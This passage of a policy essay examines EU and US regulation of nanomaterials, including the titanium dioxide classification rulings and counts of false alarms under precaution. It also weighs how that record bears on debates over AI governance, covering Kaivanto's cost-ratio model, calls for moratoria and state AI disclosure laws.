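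Other experts thought the EU had gone too far. British and Canadian authorities did not ban E171, and in 2023 the joint food-additive committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency again found no need for a numerical limit on intake. The ban is also an imperfect test of the warnings about nanomaterials, because typically fewer than half of the particles in E171 are nanoscale. If the EU was wrong, the ban had little effect on shoppers beyond making foods such as icing less white, although manufacturers had to reformulate their products.

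The second decision concerned cancer from inhaled dust. France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen by inhalation. The chemicals agency's committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 percent of particles 10 micrometres or less in diameter. Ten micrometres is a hundred times the upper bound of the nanoscale, so the measure applied to much more than nanomaterials. Manufacturers, importers and users took the Commission to court.

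Their case centred on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling titanium dioxide. Rats can develop tumours from many fairly inert dusts if they breathe so much that their lungs can no longer clear it. The committee therefore had to estimate how overloaded these rats' lungs had been. It converted the mass of dust into a volume using the density of solid titanium dioxide particles. But the particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than the solid. If half of a clump is empty space, it fills twice the volume that the committee's method would give. By using the solid's density, the committee could have underestimated the overload and trusted the study too much.

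The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. France and the Commission appealed and lost on 1 August 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). The Court of Justice agreed that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. But it held that the General Court had overstepped its role by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, which was a question for scientists.

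The ruling therefore removed the classification without finding the powder safe. The General Court had also held that the substance lacked the intrinsic capacity to cause cancer that the law requires for that classification, but the Court of Justice did not need to examine that finding. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had used the same 1995 study to conclude that very fine titanium dioxide was a potential occupational carcinogen. According to Hansen and colleagues, the institute thought the effect came mainly from particle size and surface area and was not specific to titanium dioxide. That view is close to the academies' concern in 2004 and helps explain why a label on this one substance was so open to challenge.

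### "Late lessons" and the count of false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which examined 14 cases, including asbestos, in which authorities had failed to heed early signs of harm, and drew 12 lessons. Steffen Foss Hansen and three colleagues applied those lessons to nanotechnology in 2008. According to Nanowerk's *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, they complained that the same government bodies promoted and oversaw the technology, and that many governments called for more information instead of acting. They also gave governments some credit for asking critical questions early.

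In their chapter of the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and colleagues pointed out a circular requirement in American law at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a new substance might pose an unreasonable risk before it could demand the tests that would reveal one. They also warned about nanoscale silver, which kills bacteria and which manufacturers were putting into textiles and washing machines, though they thought the evidence that it was more toxic than ordinary silver was inconclusive. The annex that classifies nanotubes has since put silver powder and nanoscale silver in the same categories for harm to human health. For aquatic life, however, it gives nanoscale silver a weighting of 1,000 in mixtures, against 10 for the powder.

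In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the same volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to count cases of the opposite mistake, over-regulation. They searched the literature and websites for alleged cases and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases they collected came from a handful of works, several of them written by well-known critics of precaution. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

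Four cases met the definition. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required warnings on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, an effect that most scientists now think has no bearing on humans. American regulators were slow to approve food irradiation, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Of the other 84 cases, 28 were real risks and 32 were still undecided. The remaining 24 fell outside the definition, 11 of them because no regulator had acted.

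Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The count shows that critics had called many real dangers imaginary, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistaken, because the sample consists of accusations, not measures. Of the 32 cases that were decided and met the definition, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. The count also cannot establish that missed harms are more common than false alarms, because the agency chose the cases in its first volume for being missed harms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

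None of the 88 cases involves a nanomaterial, but the nanomaterial disputes show how much the count depends on the definition. The Australian sunscreen scare would not count, because the government there neither restricted the particles nor required labels for them, so any harm came from people's own decisions. The annulled classification of titanium dioxide would not count either, because a flawed assessment is not strong evidence of safety.

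Another objection is that the cost of unnecessary caution is hard to see. Nobody can list the products that companies never developed, and a restriction may end the research that would have shown it was unnecessary. Food irradiation is an unusual case because economists could estimate the benefits people missed. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits were 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs, and that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could prevent many of the same illnesses, and that false alarms can stimulate invention, as when doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. Both points reduce the estimated loss from avoiding irradiation, but they don't help measure losses in cases where nobody has made an estimate.

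Successful precaution is equally hard to see, because the people it protects do not fall ill. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. If nanotubes act the same way, workers who inhaled them in the 2000s might not become ill until the 2030s or later. If few of these workers ever do, it will be hard to tell whether the nanotubes were harmless at the doses people breathed or whether laboratories and factories had kept them out of the air because of the warnings of 2004 and 2008.

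## How the nanomaterials case is used in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have drawn opposing lessons from nanomaterials, and the record gives some support to nearly all of them. Some credit public involvement for the technology's success, while others blame precaution for turning people against safe products. The case remains a minor precedent in AI policy. RAND, the American research organisation, chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering when it examined historical examples for AI governance.

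### Public involvement

Maynard and Dudley (2023), writing in The Conversation, call nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time". People in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The US government's nanotechnology programme therefore brought researchers and companies together with teachers, activists and officials, and a 2003 law made wide participation official policy. Maynard and Dudley, the first of whom also co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter with Hansen, believe this work laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. They found participation much narrower for AI in 2023, when the White House mainly consulted company chiefs and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They think people who don't understand how a technology works can often still understand how it will affect them.

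Maynard co-chaired the government's working group on health and environmental effects, so he has first-hand knowledge of the effort but is also judging his own work. The article does not compare nanotechnology with a technology that developed without such involvement. It also defines success broadly, counting products that depend on nanoscale engineering, including hardware for AI. *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study by Dionne that Microsoft published, goes further, putting the upper limit of the nanoscale at 1,000 nanometres, ten times the EU's, and quoting Bill Clinton crediting nanotechnology research with advances in computer chips and COVID-19 vaccines. The public dispute was mainly about free particles, and the success of computer chips is little evidence of how well anyone handled those.

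The evidence for involving outside groups is mixed in the case of free particles. ETC Group raised the question of toxicity before most governments acted on it. But unions and campaigners refused to help improve DuPont's framework, and researchers needed animal experiments to find out which nanotubes were dangerous.

### Hype and the whole-technology debate

Hilary Sutcliffe, who runs the organisation SocietyInside, thinks people argued about nanotechnology as a whole when they should have focused on specific materials. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), she quotes an unnamed Greenpeace campaigner who wished his side had worried less about the "ology" and more about which materials were harmful. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. Sutcliffe argues that "nanotechnology" was largely a brand for attracting research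 money, and that the 100-nanometre limit is a poor guide to whether a material is risky. She saw the same danger in robotics, where talk of humans merging with machines could distract from useful work.

The campaigner's figure of ten years is one person's guess, but the nanotube experiments support his main point, since length and stiffness mattered more than whether something counted as "nano". The parallel with AI is weaker for speculative risks, because nobody was close to building the self-copying machines of the grey goo scenario, while several companies are openly trying to build more powerful AI.

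*Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) shows how hype can cause trouble for regulators years later. Frederick Klaessig, who formerly represented the chemical company Degussa on an industry nanotechnology panel, recounts how Mihail Roco had five months in 1999 to persuade five or six US agencies to make nanotechnology a top priority. Roco offered each agency a surprise, because improvements alone did not interest people. The resulting programme promised "unique" phenomena at the nanoscale.

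That promise created a problem for the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency has 90 days to review a new chemical, and it fills gaps in the safety data with results from similar chemicals already on sale. If a nanomaterial was unique, the agency had no similar chemical to use, and the material's unknown properties might include toxicity. The Food and Drug Administration coped better because drug companies often make ambitious claims, and it already tested those claims in stages.

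Klaessig compares the likely path of AI with those of the two earlier technologies:

| Feature | AI compared with biotechnology | AI compared with nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Like | Like |
| Promises made to investors | Unlike | Like |
| Sources of invention | Like | Unlike |
| Evaluated as a process | Like | Unlike |
| Evaluated as products | Like | Like |
| Regulators' receptivity | Unlike | Unlike |
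| Creating new markets | Unlike | Like |

Like nanotechnology, AI is expected to produce results in many unrelated fields, but its inventors are more dispersed and depend less on one government programme. Unlike both nanotechnology and biotechnology, AI has no obvious regulator. The table's row on processes deserves little weight, because Klaessig first concludes that neither technology offers guidance on processes and then that AI will be like biotechnology.

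Klaessig also doubts that the public should always get involved as early as possible. At the laboratory stage, people may waste effort debating exaggerated claims, whereas a finished product gives them something definite to judge. Sunscreens illustrate the drawback of waiting, since nanoscale zinc oxide was widely used in them before manufacturers had supplied the safety data that the EU's committee wanted.

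### Stigma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes the case against precaution in *Lessons for New Technologies* (2008), a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia. He argues that unfamiliar technologies frighten people, that journalists and campaigners amplify the fear, and that regulators then burden products that may be safer than the ones they replace. He mentions AI only once, in a list of other promising technologies.

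His main nanotechnology example is Magic Nano, a German bathroom cleaner. Within days of its launch in 2006, dozens of people reported breathing problems and several went to hospital. The story made headlines worldwide, and some organisations called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology products. A few days later the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, and interest vanished even though people had been injured.

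Magic Nano shows that a label can alarm the public, but it isn't evidence that precautionary rules stigmatised safe products, because few jurisdictions had any binding rules for nanotechnology, as Marchant himself notes. The Australian sunscreen poll is better evidence for his view, though the effect it found was small.

Marchant wanted governments to reject the precautionary principle and judge each product by its own risks. The EU's classification of nanotubes by length and diameter comes close to this product-by-product approach. He also proposed letting companies volunteer for safety tests in return for a government certificate. For nanomaterials, he suggested using the "in-depth" part of the Environmental Protection Agency's stewardship programme, which few companies joined. A certificate might have attracted more, but the programme's record gives little reason to expect AI companies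 to volunteer for demanding tests.

### The wider argument over permission

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) opens his case with the Internet, not nanomaterials. Commercial use of the network was prohibited until 1989, and people saw what benefits they had missed only after governments opened it to business. Thierer argues that societies learn by trial and error and usually adapt to new technology. He says that always setting policy to guard against the worst case prevents the best outcomes. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an invention.

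Castro and McLaughlin (2019) apply similar reasoning to AI in a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argue that "speculative concerns" should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto calls their position a mirror image of super-strong precaution because it gives almost no weight to one of the two possible mistakes.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use international law to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that human rights treaties oblige states to protect life. They conclude that if AI might cause human extinction, states must regulate its development even though scientists disagree about the probability. They set out this argument in their introduction without mentioning nanomaterials.

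Winter and Bullock (2026) take a third position in *Radical Optionality*, which draws historical comparisons with nuclear power, the Internet and home taping, among others. They think Thierer's approach works only if AI never becomes powerful enough to matter for national security, since almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They also object to strict precaution, because restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states keep developing it. They add that powerful AI could prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic, so restricting it could also carry a risk of extinction.

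Both replies have merit, but neither settles what to do. The first shows that some regulation will be necessary, but not when. The second depends on how other countries would respond to restrictions. Druzin and colleagues would address this by placing an obligation on all states.

### When to stop, proceed or wait

Kaivanto's model makes part of this disagreement precise. He does not discuss nanomaterials and developed the model with AI in mind. It compares the expected cost of a false alarm with that of a missed harm:

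ratio = (probability of safety × cost of a needless ban) ÷ (probability of harm × cost of a missed harm)

Each cost is the extra cost of making the wrong decision instead of the right one. If science cannot tell safe products from harmful ones at all, a regulator should stop the product when the ratio is below 1 and allow it when the ratio is above 1.

A hypothetical product has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Allowing a harmful product would cause a loss of 100 units, and banning a safe one would cause a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 from a ban and 0.05 × 100 = 5 from approval. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.76, so the regulator should stop the product. If banning a safe product would cause a loss of 8, the expected loss from a ban rises to 7.6 and the ratio to 1.52, so the product should proceed. Two people who agree on the science can therefore reach opposite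 decisions because one thinks a needless ban would cause twice the loss.

Now suppose a free and immediate test flags 80 percent of harmful products and 10 percent of safe ones. A flagged product has about a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and one that passes has about a 1 percent chance. The expected costs are:

| Policy | Needless ban costs 4 | Needless ban costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban without testing | 3.80 | 7.60 |
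| Permit without testing | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ban only if the test flags it | 1.38 | 1.76 |

Following the test is now best in both cases, and the two people no longer need to agree on the cost of a ban. This is the middle range of Kaivanto's model, where the regulator should wait, monitor and base the decision on the evidence.

An immediate ban can be the better choice even when a test would be informative. If a missed harm would mean a loss of 10,000 units and a needless ban a loss of 4, following the same test has an expected loss of about 100, because the test misses a fifth of harmful products. Banning without testing has an expected loss of only 3.8. People who fear extinction from AI reason in much this way, and the tests would have to be far better to change their conclusion. Their opponents can dispute the probability of harm or argue that the loss from a ban would be much greater than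 4.

Kaivanto does not apply the model to the nanomaterials dispute, but it fits well. In 2003 there was almost no toxicology research on nanomaterials, so people who weighed the two mistakes only slightly differently could reasonably support opposite policies. The Edinburgh mouse experiment later gave regulators a way to distinguish long nanotubes from short ones, which made selective rules possible.

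For AI, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The small scale limits the damage from any overlooked harm while the company and regulator learn about the product. But he thinks his model cannot justify sandboxes for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many other products. Their uses are so open-ended that nobody can list the possible harms and estimate how severe each would be. He also expects interest groups to dispute the estimates even for narrower products.

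### How far the analogy holds

Except where a writer is named, the comparisons below are inferences from the nanomaterials record, not arguments taken from the literature on AI.

AI rules can go out of date much faster than rules on nanomaterials. Europe took more than fifteen years to turn the academies' main recommendation on chemicals into binding rules. The delay left people exposed to untested particles, but the rules were still relevant because titanium dioxide had not changed. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it exaggerates the fall in cost, but the model would still have fallen outside a rule meant for the most capable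 systems.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular reviews and updates as the default for emerging technologies. Europe's experience suggests that a promise to review is not enough, because the new nanomaterials rules came six years after the Commission's review.

According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), regulators learned from nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island, whereas people who warn of AI catastrophe often describe it as irreversible. They argue that humans would get no second chance if they lost control of a powerful system. The paper also includes the counterargument that most AI failures today are observable and allow developers to improve.

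Nanomaterials can pose both reversible and irreversible risks. A shop can stop selling a sunscreen, but nobody can collect free particles from soil or remove long nanotubes from a worker's lungs. Similarly, a company cannot recall an AI model that people have downloaded, though it can switch off one that runs on its own computers. The academies were strictest about deliberate releases into the environment. The equivalent for AI would be to require stronger evidence before a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to copy.

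Toxicologists could compare long and short nanotubes in mice within a week, although the official hazard classification took much longer. AI is harder to test because the same model can write a letter or help someone break into a computer. Winter and Bullock point out that developers may be unaware of what their own systems can do. A nanotube also cannot respond to a safety rule, whereas *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns that some technologies, or the people operating them, may find ways around such rules.

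Early proposals for regulating AI often applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, much as the EU's chemicals law applies above a certain mass. Both quantities are easier to measure than danger, but the thresholds can miss a potent substance made in a small amount or a capable model trained with little computing power. For particles of a given size, the relation between mass and surface area is fixed, so regulators can correct a mass threshold for it once. A computing threshold needs repeated correction because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing power.

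Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which AI models a law covers, since it can update the definition faster than a legislature. The Commission had a similar power over the technical annexes of the chemicals law but was slow to use it for nanoforms. Officials who can update a definition quickly also need a reason to do so.

### Moratorium, approval and disclosure

The best-known call for an AI moratorium, an open letter of March 2023, asked for a six-month pause in development. It was closer to ETC Group's later demands, which concerned research, than to its first, which concerned only commercial production. It faces the same objection that researchers need to study a technology to learn whether it is safe. Druzin and colleagues note that no pause took place. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that the United States or Europe would soon adopt a treaty against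 frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres.

Prior approval would resemble the academies' proposal for nanoparticle ingredients in cosmetics. Winter and Bullock oppose a comparable licensing system for AI, which would authorise only models already proven safe. They do want governments to test models, and regret that Congress has not taken seriously a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to set up a federal evaluation programme. An approval process as slow as the one for nanoscale zinc oxide would be useless for AI models that companies replace within months. But regulators can work quickly only if they have good tests and receive the data on time.

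Most AI safety laws so far rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the New York law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI disclose more detail, some of it only to regulators. These laws require less than the EU's nanoform rules, under which a company must provide safety data on the form of the material it sells. According to Winter and Bullock, the state laws mainly require companies to produce documents like those they were already publishing voluntarily.

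Compulsory disclosure should work better for frontier AI than voluntary reporting did for nanomaterials. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which had to deal with many manufacturers, estimated that it missed most of the nanomaterials on sale. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule for AI that would have covered only about five companies, so a missing report would have been obvious. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Even full reporting does not guarantee that the reports are sound, as the European Chemicals Agency found with nanoform dossiers. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend independent audits as the next step.

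Winter and Bullock's larger proposal is that governments prepare to regulate AI but not impose heavy restrictions yet. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this, because they think AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also support rules that take effect only after a specified event. Critics worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials must supervise it.

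Britain's experience with nanomaterials supports the case for the spending, since underfunded research left regulators there without the data to set exposure limits. But regulators also had no legal power to stop releases of free nanoparticles unless they had evidence of harm, and more staff would not have given them that power. For AI, the conditional rules would have to specify in advance what evidence triggers them and what regulators may then do.
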